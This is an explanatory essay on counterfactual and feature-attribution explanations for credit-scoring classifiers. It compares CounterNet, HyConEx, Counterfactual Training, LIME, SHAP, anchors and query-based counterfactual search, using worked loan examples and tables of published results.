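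Minimising a weighted sum of all three losses works badly. L₁ pushes the prediction for x towards its true label, while L₂ pushes the prediction for a nearly identical x′ the other way, so the two partly cancel out. On the Adult dataset, which uses census records to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, this method produced valid counterfactuals for only 64% of people. L₂ also rewards a predictor for reacting strongly to tiny changes, making it easier to fool.

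The final version, published in 2023, alternates between two updates for each batch of records. One reduces L₁, and the other reduces L₂ and L₃ by adjusting only the generator, with the encoder and predictor frozen.

The counterfactuals therefore have no effect on the predictor's training, and deleting the generator would not change any predictions. CounterNet's explanations come with the model, but they fail the nativeness condition from the previous section. CounterNet is therefore not strictly explainable by design and is closer to an ordinary classifier with a very well-matched explainer.

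### CounterNet's results

A January 2022 version of the CounterNet paper covers six datasets. In that version, the second update could also change the predictor. Guo and colleagues compared CounterNet's accuracy with that of the same encoder and predictor trained without a generator. The last column gives the range for three methods that run a new search for each case.

| Dataset | Accuracy without generator | CounterNet accuracy | CounterNet validity | CounterNet time | Search time |
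|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.831 | 0.828 | 99.5% | 0.6 ms | 1.4–4.7 s |
| Home-equity credit (HELOC) | 0.717 | 0.716 | 98.8% | 0.4 ms | 1.3–3.9 s |
| Online course dropouts | 0.934 | 0.929 | 99.5% | 0.8 ms | 1.7–5.5 s |
| Student exam results | 0.908 | 0.920 | 98.7% | 1.0 ms | 1.9–7.3 s |
| Titanic survival | 0.816 | 0.821 | 100% | 1.4 ms | 1.5–7.9 s |
| Breast cancer | 0.972 | 0.958 | 100% | 0.3 ms | 1.0–2.9 s |

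The 2022 version gives 54.8 seconds for the slowest search on course dropouts, but the final version gives 5.48, so the larger figure probably has a misplaced decimal point.

The accuracy differences go both ways and average about 0.7 percentage points in size. The largest of these losses, on breast cancer, probably amounts to two patients, because the reported figures fit a test set of 143. Accuracy fell further on a task with seven classes of forest, from 0.911 to 0.887. There, CounterNet's counterfactuals were also about twice as far from the original inputs as those from a plain search, although the search succeeded in only 92% of cases.

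The difference in speed is large but often doesn't matter. If each counterfactual takes 1.5 seconds, a bank could find them for 10,000 refused applicants in a little over four hours, which is fast enough if it replies by letter. Getting a counterfactual in milliseconds matters if the customer is waiting for an answer on a phone.

The speed also doesn't depend on training the classifier and generator together. Any trained generator can produce counterfactuals quickly, including one trained for an existing classifier. The final version of the paper shows this with results on four larger datasets. The table gives averages across these datasets, and distance is the average change per feature on a scale from 0 to 1.

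| Method | Validity | Distance | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 92% | 0.145 | 1.3–1.7 s |
| External generator (VAE-CF) | 70% | 0.206 | 1.3–1.8 ms |
| External generator that retries until it succeeds (C-CHVAE) | 100% | 0.226 | 3–568 ms |
| CounterNet | 100% | 0.132 | 0.4–0.8 ms |

CounterNet's advantage is combining full validity with short distances. Plain search came fairly close on distance and found smaller changes on one of the four datasets, but it failed more often.

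Most of those failures come from categorical features. Gradient descent moves in small steps, but a categorical feature has no intermediate values between, for example, "high-school graduate" and "bachelor's degree". In the 2022 results, plain search reached 100% validity on the three datasets with mainly numerical features, but only 76% to 91% on the three with mainly categorical ones.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether counterfactuals remain valid after rounding, by undoing every change too small for a person to act on and running the result through the classifier again. On the breast cancer data, CounterNet's validity fell from 100% to 94%, while the three searches fell from at least 99% to between 20% and 70%. Two of the searches had found much smaller changes than CounterNet, but all three apparently stopped so close to the boundary that rounding moved many of their counterfactuals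 back across it. A target debt ratio of 0.3999 for Ana would have the same problem.

A valid counterfactual can still be bad advice. One person in the Adult data had finished high school and worked 48 hours a week. CounterNet's counterfactual raised their predicted income above $50,000 by giving them a doctorate and a 33.5-hour week, but there is no reason to expect that working fewer hours would raise their actual pay. The generator can obey simple limits, such as keeping gender fixed, with almost no loss of validity or increase in distance. However, it has no model of cause and effect, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge.

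### How HyConEx reads a counterfactual from its weights

HyConEx connects the counterfactual more closely to the prediction. It uses a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another model, to generate a separate linear classifier for every input, as *Interpretable Mesomorphic Networks for Tabular Data* did earlier. This classifier has a row of weights Wₖ for each class k. The score for each class is the sum of the features weighted by that row, plus a constant, and HyConEx predicts the class with the highest score.

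The row for any other class m also gives the counterfactual for that class:

x′ = x − Wₘ

Suppose a bank uses HyConEx and measures Ana's features in the distance units from her table. Her debt ratio of 0.5 is 2.5 units, and her one year in the job is 0.2 units. If her weights for approval are 0.6 for debt and −0.1 for employment, subtracting them gives a counterfactual of 1.9 units for debt and 0.3 for employment. This means cutting her debt ratio to 0.38 and staying in the job for another six months.

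Anyone who reads the same row as a feature attribution would conclude the opposite, because a weight of +0.6 means that more debt raises Ana's total for approval. Subtracting a row from the input always lowers that row's own total, here by 0.6² + 0.1² = 0.37. The counterfactual can still succeed because HyConEx generates a new linear classifier, with new weights, to decide the changed application.

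HyConEx meets the nativeness condition, since editing a row changes both the prediction and the counterfactual. But Ana's weights alone don't explain why the changed application would succeed, because that depends on the hypernetwork, which is as opaque as any other neural network.

The weights also have to learn this second job. Besides the ordinary classification loss, Marszalek and colleagues add a loss for every alternative class m:

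0.8 × (loss if x′ isn't classified as m) + 0.1 × (distance from x to x′) + 0.1 × max(δ − p(x′ | m), 0)

The last term measures plausibility. A separate network estimates p(x′ | m), which is high where records of class m are common, and the term penalizes the model if this estimate falls below a threshold δ. All three terms update the hypernetwork that makes the predictions, whereas in the final CounterNet they would not update the predictor.

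An experiment on the HELOC data shows the effect of each loss term. With the classification loss alone, none of the counterfactuals were valid. Adding the first term raised validity to 100%, but the changes were large, with a total distance of 6.39, and none of the counterfactuals were plausible. Adding the distance term reduced the total distance to 0.10, and 39% were plausible. The complete loss, which adds the plausibility term, raised that share to 60% but made the average change about four times larger, with a distance of 0.42.

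### HyConEx's accuracy

Marszalek and colleagues tested HyConEx on 18 datasets from the OpenML repository. Its average AUC was about 0.015 below CatBoost's. It beat CatBoost on four datasets, tied on two and trailed on twelve, six of them by more than 0.03. The table shows some of the largest differences in each direction.

| OpenML dataset | Logistic regression | CatBoost | Linear classifier per input, no counterfactuals | HyConEx |
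|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41142 | 0.742 | 0.822 | 0.775 | 0.725 |
| 1590 | 0.903 | 0.930 | 0.915 | 0.872 |
| 1489 | 0.805 | 0.948 | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| 41164 | 0.898 | 0.935 | 0.902 | 0.895 |
| 31 | 0.775 | 0.790 | 0.751 | 0.799 |
| 1464 | 0.749 | 0.709 | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The fourth column shows results for the earlier design without counterfactuals, which helps to identify how much of the loss comes from adding them. On dataset 41142, the earlier design already trails CatBoost by 0.047, and HyConEx loses another 0.050. Across all 18 datasets, HyConEx averages about 0.009 less than the earlier design. Marszalek and colleagues conclude that generating counterfactuals doesn't compromise accuracy, which is roughly true on average but not for the individual datasets.

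Logistic regression scored higher than HyConEx on seven of the 18 datasets, and its counterfactuals need no generator or search. For example, if an applicant's log-odds are −0.5 and each cut of 0.1 in the debt ratio adds 0.4, a cut of 0.125 reaches the decision boundary exactly. A developer should therefore try a transparent model first, since it may predict better and give exact counterfactuals.

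### HyConEx's counterfactuals against external methods

The next table compares HyConEx with three external methods on the HELOC data. PPCEF searches for counterfactuals and, like HyConEx, uses an estimate of how common similar records are. CEGP guides its search with typical examples of each class. A counterfactual counts as plausible if its estimated density is above the median for the training data, so half of the training records would fail this test.

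| Method | Validity | Distance | Plausible | Time for the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 99.8% | 0.345 | 3% | 7.3 hours |
| CEGP | 100% | 0.027 | 43% | 11.8 hours |
| PPCEF | 99.3% | 0.457 | 99.9% | 8 minutes |
| HyConEx | 99.7% | 0.416 | 60% | 0.019 seconds |

On this dataset, external methods did better than HyConEx on everything except speed. CEGP found changes about 15 times smaller than HyConEx's, and PPCEF found far more plausible counterfactuals at a similar distance. Plausibility scores favour PPCEF and HyConEx somewhat, because both optimise the kind of density that the scores measure.

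The results differ when many features are categorical, as they did for CounterNet. On Adult, all of HyConEx's counterfactuals were valid and 86% were plausible, while 67% of PPCEF's were valid and CEGP found a counterfactual for 43% of people. On a dataset of Australian credit applications, 36% of PPCEF's counterfactuals were valid, compared with all of HyConEx's. Two independent groups have found that built-in generators handle categorical features better than gradient-based searches do. This is probably the best practical argument for built-in generators, although an external search that switches between whole categories instead of taking small steps might do equally well.

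### Differences between the two comparisons

Guo and colleagues used the external methods to explain a separate network that had the same encoder and predictor design as CounterNet but was trained for accuracy alone. Some of the difference in distance could therefore come from the networks, because every method finds smaller changes when the boundary is closer to the data. The 2022 results are more susceptible to this problem because the counterfactual losses could move CounterNet's boundary during training.

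In a more informative experiment from the final version, Guo and colleagues trained an ordinary predictor, froze it, and then trained CounterNet's generator to explain it. Validity hardly changed, at 99% or more, but the distances were 22% to 87% larger than with simultaneous training. The predictor in the final version doesn't learn from counterfactuals, so it can't have made the generator's task easier by adapting to it. The benefit more likely comes from how the generator learns, perhaps because it starts while the boundary is still simple. If so, a better training schedule might give an external generator much of the same advantage.

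Marszalek and colleagues used every method to explain the same classifier, HyConEx. This removes the difference between networks but gives HyConEx another advantage, because its training had already adjusted the classifier to make its own counterfactuals succeed. Testing only on HyConEx also provides little evidence about external search on other classifiers. A bank might prefer CatBoost for its accuracy and explain it with an external method, but neither study tests that combination.

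The two designs have also never been compared directly. Marszalek and colleagues describe HyConEx as the first deep learning model to combine predictions and counterfactuals, but their references don't include CounterNet, which did so four years earlier. *Self-Interpretable Time Series Prediction with Counterfactual Explanations* (Yan and Wang, 2023) had also already described a model that produces its own counterfactuals, for time series. HyConEx's mechanism is new, however, because its counterfactual comes from the weights that make the prediction. The HyConEx and CounterNet studies both used the Adult and HELOC datasets, but they measured accuracy and distance differently, so their figures can't show which design is better.

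### Training a classifier that is easier to search

A developer can also keep the search external and train the classifier so that searches find better counterfactuals. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) propose this approach in *Counterfactual Training*, and it works with any neural network architecture.

An ordinary network can give high scores to inputs unlike any real case. For example, it might approve a 30-year-old with 40 years in the same job, because its training data had no examples of such cases being rejected. If a search stops at such an input, the result correctly reflects the network's behavior, and the fault is in what the network learned.

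Each round of Counterfactual Training works as follows:

1. The program picks some training records, assigns each one a different target class, and draws a real record from that class.
2. It searches for counterfactuals of the picked records, using the network as it currently stands.
3. For each successful search, it adjusts the network to raise the target-class score of the real record and lower that of the counterfactual. As the counterfactuals come to resemble real records, these two adjustments increasingly cancel out.
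4. It also takes inputs from early in each search, when no feature has changed by more than a small amount, and trains the network to keep giving them their original label. This makes the network harder to fool with tiny changes.

The developer can protect features that people can't change, such as age. The program gives the real record and the counterfactual the same age before comparing them. Implausible ages no longer incur a penalty, so the network has to use other features to distinguish the classes. For simple linear models, Altmeyer and colleagues prove that this protection makes the classifier relatively less sensitive to the protected feature under certain assumptions about the data.

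They compared the method with ordinary training on nine datasets. The table covers the four real tabular datasets. Its middle columns show how much closer counterfactuals came to real records of the target class, and how much smaller the necessary changes became when age was protected.

| Dataset | Gain in plausibility | Reduction in distance, age protected | Validity, ordinary training | Validity, Counterfactual Training |
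|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0% | 4% (not significant) | 99% | 68% |
| California housing | 11% | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 10% | −18% | 100% | 72% |
| GiveMeSomeCredit | 11% | 66% | 100% | 94% |

Plausibility improved modestly on these four datasets and much more on some of the artificial ones. By a second measure, which compares whole groups of records, it improved by 25% to 63% on the same four. The networks also became much more resistant to deliberately misleading inputs and lost little accuracy on ordinary inputs, except on GiveMeSomeCredit.

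The fall in validity is a serious drawback. On the credit card data, searches on the specially trained network failed in more than a quarter of cases. Altmeyer and colleagues expect this, because the method removes implausible counterfactuals that require only small changes, and they argue that longer searches would succeed more often. They may be right, but a refused applicant would find an imperfect counterfactual more useful than none.

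Protecting age may not stop the network from using it indirectly, because other features can reveal a person's age. On GiveMeSomeCredit, the network became more sensitive to age by one measure, even though the changes needed for approval were much smaller. A lender could also misuse the method by protecting the wrong features, leaving some groups with only changes that are especially hard for them to make.

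With this method, an auditor could run a search on the trained network without using its owner's software, whereas a built-in generator ties the explanation to one program. But the reported gains come from tests with the same kind of search that the researchers used in training, so other searches may benefit less.

### The price of a built-in generator

CounterNet and HyConEx can each explain only the classifier they contain, so neither could explain why Model B refused Ben. CounterNet's generator needs the encoder's output and the predictor's internal values, and HyConEx needs a row of weights, none of which Model B supplies.

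Guo and colleagues say that post-hoc methods are the right choice for explaining someone else's model. They also adapt CounterNet to this task by training its predictor on the other model's outputs instead of the true labels. Validity was then 98% to 99%, and the average distance was about 11% larger than CounterNet's usual figure. But this makes CounterNet a surrogate, so a user would have to test each counterfactual on the original model to see whether it works there.

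This design also has drawbacks for the classifier's owner. Training CounterNet took about three times as long as training the predictor alone. If the bank retrains its classifier, it has to retrain the generator too, and it can't switch to CatBoost without giving up the generator. Retraining can also invalidate the advice that earlier applicants received. Guo, Jia and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust counterfactual Explanations via an End-to-End Training Approach*, address this last problem by training for counterfactuals that should remain valid after retraining.

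External generators are more flexible. *DiCoFlex* (Furman, Movsum-zada et al., 2025) learns from labelled data, works with any classifier and produces several different counterfactuals in a single pass. Users can also change which features must stay fixed without retraining it. CounterNet gives each applicant only one counterfactual, and HyConEx gives one for each alternative class, so an applicant who can't follow the advice has no second option for reaching the same class.

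## Explaining an external classifier by querying it

Unlike CounterNet and HyConEx, model-agnostic methods can explain Model B. They change some of an applicant's details, submit the altered versions to the model and summarise how its output changes. LIME and SHAP produce feature attributions, the anchors method produces a rule, and counterfactual search looks for an altered application that gets a different decision.

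Model A is a good test because its rules are known. Suppose Dina has no missed payments, a debt ratio of 0.3 and three years in her job. She meets all three conditions, scores 6 and gets her loan.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give this procedure:

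1. Make N altered copies of the input. Each copy z keeps a random selection of the original features and replaces the rest.
2. Submit every copy and record the output f(z), which can be a probability or just 1 for yes and 0 for no.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original x: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).
4. Pick at most K features and fit the linear model g that minimises Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))². Here z′ is a list of 1s and 0s that records which features the copy kept.

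The coefficients of g are the explanation. The user chooses the distance, the number of features K, the replacement values and σ, which sets the size of the neighbourhood. Replacing a feature means deleting a word in a text or greying out a patch in a photograph.

Ribeiro and colleagues explained one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees by querying it once for each of 5,000 copies. This took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

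Dina has only three yes-or-no features, so there are eight possible copies. Suppose the replacement values come from a reference applicant who meets none of the conditions, and LIME sees only Model A's decisions. If all eight copies count equally, the coefficients are 0.75 for payments, 0.25 for debt and 0.25 for employment. If σ is so small that copies with two or more replacements hardly count, the coefficients are 1, 0 and 0. Both results are accurate, because a missed payment is the only single change that would lose Dina her loan, but debt and employment matter when several features change together.

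LIME can describe a model only in terms of the features the user gives it. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", a prediction that no list of present and absent patches can explain. A linear model may also fit the classifier badly, even close to the input. The user can check the fit on the altered copies already submitted, without more queries.

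### Shapley values and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replace LIME's free choice of weights with one derived from game theory. Their method, SHAP, gives feature i the value

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

M is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S of features that doesn't include i. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have Dina's values and the others have the reference applicant's. The formula is equivalent to switching features from the reference applicant's values to Dina's one at a time, noting how much switching feature i changes the output, and averaging that change over every possible order.

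With the same reference applicant and only Model A's decisions, the switches have these effects:

| Order of switching | Payments | Debt | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, debt, employment | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Payments, employment, debt | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Debt, payments, employment | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Debt, employment, payments | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Employment, payments, debt | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Employment, debt, payments | 1 | 0 | 0 |
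| Average (Shapley value) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

If the output is the score instead, each switch adds the same number of points in every order, so the values are 3, 2 and 1.

Both sets of values are correct, but the first divides up the change from refusal to approval, while the second divides up Dina's 6 points. Low debt earns twice as many points as time in the job, but either is enough to get an applicant with a clean record approved, so they count equally towards the decision.

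An outsider who sees only decisions gets 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. No number of further queries would reveal the 3, 2 and 1 points, because a table awarding 2, 1 and 1 points with a threshold of 3 would make the same decisions.

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) shows how much the two answers can differ. In one example, the feature with the largest Shapley value for the score has no effect on the decision, because the score is already past the threshold whenever that feature could add to it. The paper also shows that two models can have identical Shapley values for a decision even though one model reverses the decision when either of two features changes and the other reverses it only when both change. Dina's values likewise don't show that she would lose the loan if she missed a payment or failed both of the other conditions, but would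 keep it if she failed only one of those two.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties. They add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the reference's, they give nothing to absent features, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. They also show that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights. For Dina's approval, the results of the same regression depend on how it weights the copies:

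| Weighting of the copies | Payments | Debt | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies with one replacement dominate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All copies count equally | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shapley weights | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The theorem determines the weights but not the reference. Users often average over many reference applicants, and the usual shortcut fills in each missing feature as if it were independent of the others. This can create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job. Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue that the replacement values should depend on who will read the explanation. A manager may want to know that an income was below average, but a refused applicant learns more from a comparison with similar people the bank approved.

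Calculating exact Shapley values requires the classifier's output for every combination of features, which takes 8 queries for three features and 1,048,576 for twenty. Software therefore samples the combinations. The documentation for the SHAP package gives a default of 2,048 evaluations plus two per feature, or 2,088 for twenty features. Using many reference applicants multiplies the number of queries, because each combination is run with each applicant. The R package *kernelshap* calculates exact values by default for up to eight features and uses up to 200 reference rows, so one explanation with eight features can take about 51,000 queries.

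### Anchors

An anchor is a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction, whatever the applicant's other features are. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, use two measures to define it:

precision(A) = share of altered copies satisfying rule A that get the original prediction

coverage(A) = share of all altered copies that satisfy A

The user sets a minimum precision, usually 95%, and decides how to generate the copies. For tables, the method needs a sample of realistic records as well as query access. It fixes the features in the rule and takes the rest from those records. The search works as follows:

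1. Start with a rule that has no conditions.
2. Create candidates by adding one of the applicant's own feature values to the rule.
3. Query copies that satisfy each candidate to estimate its precision, and spend most of the queries on candidates that are hard to rank.
4. Keep the ten best candidates and extend them in the same way. Of all the rules that reach the minimum precision with high confidence, return the one with the greatest coverage.

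Suppose 80% of applicants have no missed payments, 50% have low debt and 60% have been in their job for at least two years, and these features are independent. For Dina, each one-condition rule has a precision of 80%, which is too low. Two of the two-condition rules reach 100%. "No missed payments and low debt" covers 40% of applicants, while "no missed payments and at least two years in the job" covers 48%, so the search returns the second. That rule leaves out Dina's debt, although low debt would have been just as good a reason.

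Anchors need only the predicted label, but the number of queries varies from case to case. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *MAnchors*, report that it is in the thousands. In their tests, an explanation took 0.18 seconds for boosted trees predicting income and 513 seconds for Llama 3 8B, a language model, classifying film reviews. They then stored rough rules from earlier explanations and adapted them to similar inputs. For Llama, this cut the queries by 87% and the time to 59 seconds, although the average rule grew from 4.3 conditions to 5.4.

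Anchors often apply to only a small share of cases. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested three types of model on three datasets, the average anchor covered between 1% and 29% of the test cases. Anchors get especially long near the boundary between two classes. For one man whom a model gave a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor had nine conditions, including his race, age range and occupation. It was accurate, but it mainly showed that almost any change would have reversed the prediction.

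### Searching for counterfactuals with queries alone

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed counterfactuals as explanations that don't try to show how the model works inside, and introduced the standard objective for finding them. The search requires an input, a desired outcome, a measure of distance, and a list of the features that may change and their allowed values.

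The simplest search tries every change to one feature, then every change to two, and so on until the decision changes. If the nearest counterfactual needs three changes, this can take 1,350 queries with 20 yes-or-no features and 166,750 with 100.

Searching a single numerical feature takes far fewer queries. If Model A refuses Ana with a debt ratio of 0.5 and approves her with 0.3, an auditor can locate the threshold to within 0.01 with five more queries, because each one halves the remaining range.

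Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, found a much better search for monotone models, in which improving a feature can never turn an approval into a refusal. The simple search takes about d^O(Δ) queries, where d is the number of features and Δ is the number of changes needed. Theirs takes S^O(Δ) × log d, where S is the largest number of features, for any one input, that could each reverse the decision alone. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better. Model A has an S of 2, and adding 97 questions that the model ignores to its application form would not change that.

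The algorithm needs only yes-or-no answers, but the user has to know which direction counts as an improvement. This is obvious for missed payments. Model B is also monotone if its accepted postcodes are ranked above its excluded ones, but an outsider doesn't know which postcodes it accepts.

### Plausible counterfactuals with P2CE

To keep counterfactuals plausible, de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2026), in *P2CE*, build a check for realistic applicants into the search. The user chooses a grid of allowed values for each feature and a maximum number of changes, which was three in their single-distance tests. The program then builds up changes one feature at a time and drops a line of search in any of these cases:

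- An earlier solution is at least as good on every measure of distance.
- The remaining changes can't raise the score to the threshold. The program estimates the largest possible increase from SHAP values, so if the score is 0.30, the threshold is 0.50 and the other features could add at most 0.15, it stops there.
- An isolation forest, which detects records that are unusually easy to separate from the rest, finds that the changes made so far already rule out a realistic applicant.

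It returns several solutions, each with a different trade-off between the average change, the largest change and the number of features changed. The table compares it on neural networks with MAPOCAM, the method it extends, and DiCE, a popular alternative. Each result comes from 50 people, and outliers are counterfactuals that a separate detector classified as unrealistic.

| Dataset | MAPOCAM outliers | P2CE outliers | DiCE outliers | MAPOCAM time | P2CE time | DiCE time |
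|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 14% | 5% | 20% | 49.6 s | 9.3 s | 0.2 s |
| Taiwan credit cards | 11% | 1% | 93% | 118.5 s | 0.8 s | 0.3 s |
| Adult | 58% | 11% | 87% | 6.2 s | 2.3 s | 0.2 s |

P2CE's solutions were nearly as good on distance as MAPOCAM's and much better than DiCE's. But even a realistic profile may not be one that the person can attain. For one unmarried person in the Adult data who worked 30 hours a week, two of DiCE's suggestions included working 97 hours a week. P2CE's three suggestions were more believable, but all of them included getting married.

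De Oliveira and colleagues call P2CE model-agnostic, but a person who sees only decisions couldn't use the version they tested, because it needs scores and a dataset to train the outlier detector. Their tests also used versions of SHAP that read the model's internals. An outsider could calculate SHAP values from queries instead, but exact values for 1,000 records with ten features each would take about a million queries, even with a single reference applicant.

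The label "model-agnostic" can also be misleading in other cases. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhang, Barr and Paisley, 2025) uses it for a method that works with any differentiable classifier but needs the classifier's gradients, which query access doesn't provide.

### Why no fast search can guarantee the nearest counterfactual

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects proofs of how hard it is to find the nearest counterfactual. Fast algorithms exist for decision trees, simple linear classifiers and monotone models. For ordinary neural networks and ensembles of trees, the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

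Finding a nearly optimal answer is also hard. Artelt and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a total value of the standard search objective within even an exponentially large factor of the best one. This applies to neural networks with a single hidden layer, sums of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models. Their proofs encode logic puzzles known to be hard as models, so a fast search with such a guarantee would also solve the puzzles.

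The theorems apply even to someone who has the complete model. Query access can't make the problem easier, because someone with the model could answer the same queries and run the same search. So when an applicant's search of a neural network finds nothing, a counterfactual may still exist unless the search covered every permitted change.

These are worst-case results for yes-or-no features. They don't show how hard the problem is for continuous features in general, or that typical credit models are as difficult as the puzzles. Artelt and colleagues recommend looking for a reasonable counterfactual instead of the best one. This seems right for applicants, who need a change they can make more than proof that no smaller change would work.

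### What the methods return for Ben's refusal by Model B

Model B refuses Ben, who has no missed payments, low debt and one year in the job, because of his postcode. Suppose an auditor sees only the decisions and uses a reference applicant who meets all three conditions and lives in an accepted postcode. The results depend on whether the auditor lets the postcode vary:

| Method | Postcode can vary | Postcode stays the same as Ben's |
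|---|---|---|
| LIME | −1 for postcode, 0 for everything else | 0 for everything |
| SHAP | −1 for postcode, 0 for everything else | 0 for everything |
| Anchors | Refuse if the applicant lives in Ben's postcode | Refuse if the applicant has no missed payments |
| Counterfactual search | Change to an accepted postcode | Nothing found |

All four methods find the cause when the postcode can vary. They don't reveal which other postcodes the bank excludes.

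The anchor is the most misleading result when the postcode is fixed. Model B refuses every copy, so every rule has a precision of 100%, and the search picks the one with the greatest coverage. A clean record then looks like a reason for refusal. The auditor can check for this by submitting copies without imposing any rule's conditions. If they all get the same decision, the anchor does not explain the refusal.

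The zeros are more useful because they show that Model B would refuse Ben even if he met all three conditions, so something outside the auditor's list must be responsible. If the auditor leaves out the postcode, the system may fill in a default one that the bank accepts. Model B would then approve the application, and the auditor would be explaining a decision that Ben never received.

The Shapley values also depend on the reference applicant. If the reference applicant meets none of the conditions but lives in an accepted postcode, Model B refuses both Ben and the reference applicant, so the values must add up to zero. They are +1/6 for payments, +1/6 for debt and −1/3 for postcode. These values are correct, but they make the postcode look like just one of several influences, even though changing it alone would get Ben his loan.

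### Advantages and running costs

Explaining a model by querying it doesn't change the model, so it needs no retraining and loses no accuracy. The owner can also replace the model without anyone having to learn a new form of explanation, as Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out.

Ribeiro and colleagues also used LIME to compare two classifiers that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. One was 94% accurate on test data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The other classifier was less accurate on the test data but used more sensible words, and Ribeiro and colleagues judged it much better.

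A bank choosing between suppliers could compare their models this way, as long as it uses the same applicants, reference and neighbourhood for each. When Ben is compared with the reference applicant who meets all three conditions, SHAP gives the postcode a value of 0 under Model A and −1 under Model B.

The cost arises with each explanation rather than during training. If a supplier charges one cent per query, an explanation with 5,000 LIME samples costs €50, and explaining 10,000 refusals costs €500,000. A SHAP explanation with twenty features and one reference applicant costs about €21. Testing a specific suspicion, such as whether a postcode caused a refusal, takes only one or two queries, so it is a good starting point for an auditor with a small budget.

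## Testing what a post-hoc explanation shows about the model

LIME and SHAP produce feature scores for any classifier that accepts queries, even when the scores describe the classifier badly. An auditor with query access can check an explanation by running the method again on the same input, running it on a slightly changed input, comparing the result with another method's, and changing the listed features to see how the model's output changes.

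### Repeating the explanation

LIME and SHAP both use random samples, so rerunning either for the same applicant can give a different result. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures LIME's consistency by the average rank correlation between all pairs of runs. The average is 1 if every run ranks the features in the same order.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times on each case, drawing 100 new reference people each time and keeping the model fixed. For a neural network on the GiveMeSomeCredit loan data, the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs. A more careful way of sampling the reference people lowered this to 32.0%. Results were steadier on the smaller German credit dataset, where the usual top feature came first in about 96% of runs. But for one applicant there, whom the network refused with high confidence,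 two runs shared none of their top three features. One run listed the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, while the other listed savings, the checking account and credit history.

The attributions hardly changed. When several features have nearly equal attributions, a small random error can reorder them. If debt has an attribution of 0.050 and employment 0.048, an error of 0.003 can put employment first. An American refusal notice lists the principal reasons without the numbers, so the applicant would see the new order but not how small the difference was.

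*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) reports much less variation. For a random forest predicting income on the Adult data, the median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME. Patel's reruns seem to have kept the same 40 reference people and redrawn only the combinations of features, which would remove one major source of variation. The model and dataset were also different, so an auditor needs to measure the variation for the model in question, which can be expensive. With ten features and 100 reference people, one SHAP run takes about 100,000 queries. At one cent per query, five runs for one applicant would cost about €5,000.

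No single run is reliable if the runs differ widely, but even when they agree, the explanation may be misleading. Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing the reference people with averages of similar people, which made the runs nearly identical. On GiveMeSomeCredit, however, the top three features differed substantially from those calculated with the whole training set in 78% to 90% of comparisons. Using averages changed what was being compared, so the consistent results didn't address the user's original question.

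### Changing the input slightly

Patel also tested how explanations respond to a change that barely affects the predictions. Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band before passing it to the forest. With three bands of equal width, every age under about 41 became 29.2. The last two columns show how much the attribution for age changed, as a multiple of how much it normally changes between runs.

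| Number of bands | Predictions that changed class | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8% | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 1.7% | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.8% | 3.4 | 0.06 |

The change in LIME's results with five or ten bands would have looked like an effect of the banding without the comparison to normal variation. The top three features typically stayed the same for both methods, so the rankings were dependable, but the amounts were not. Hwang and colleagues found the opposite for reruns. An auditor should test the rankings or the amounts, depending on which the reader will use.

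A large change in the explanation can be correct, like the jump in Model A's attribution at a debt ratio of 0.4. Patel shows that, for SHAP, banding the ages is mathematically the same as changing the ages of both the person being explained and the reference people, then explaining the original forest. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, point out that stability proves little, since a method that gave everyone the same explanation would be perfectly stable, however wrong it was. An auditor can often tell whether a large change is justified by querying the model on some inputs between the two cases. If the output jumps or changes direction there, the explanations should differ.

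In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) average the similarity of SHAP values over pairs of texts with the same label, then repeat the measurement on paraphrases. Two film reviews can be positive for different reasons, so a change in SHAP values between a review and its paraphrase is stronger evidence of a fault than low similarity between different reviews.

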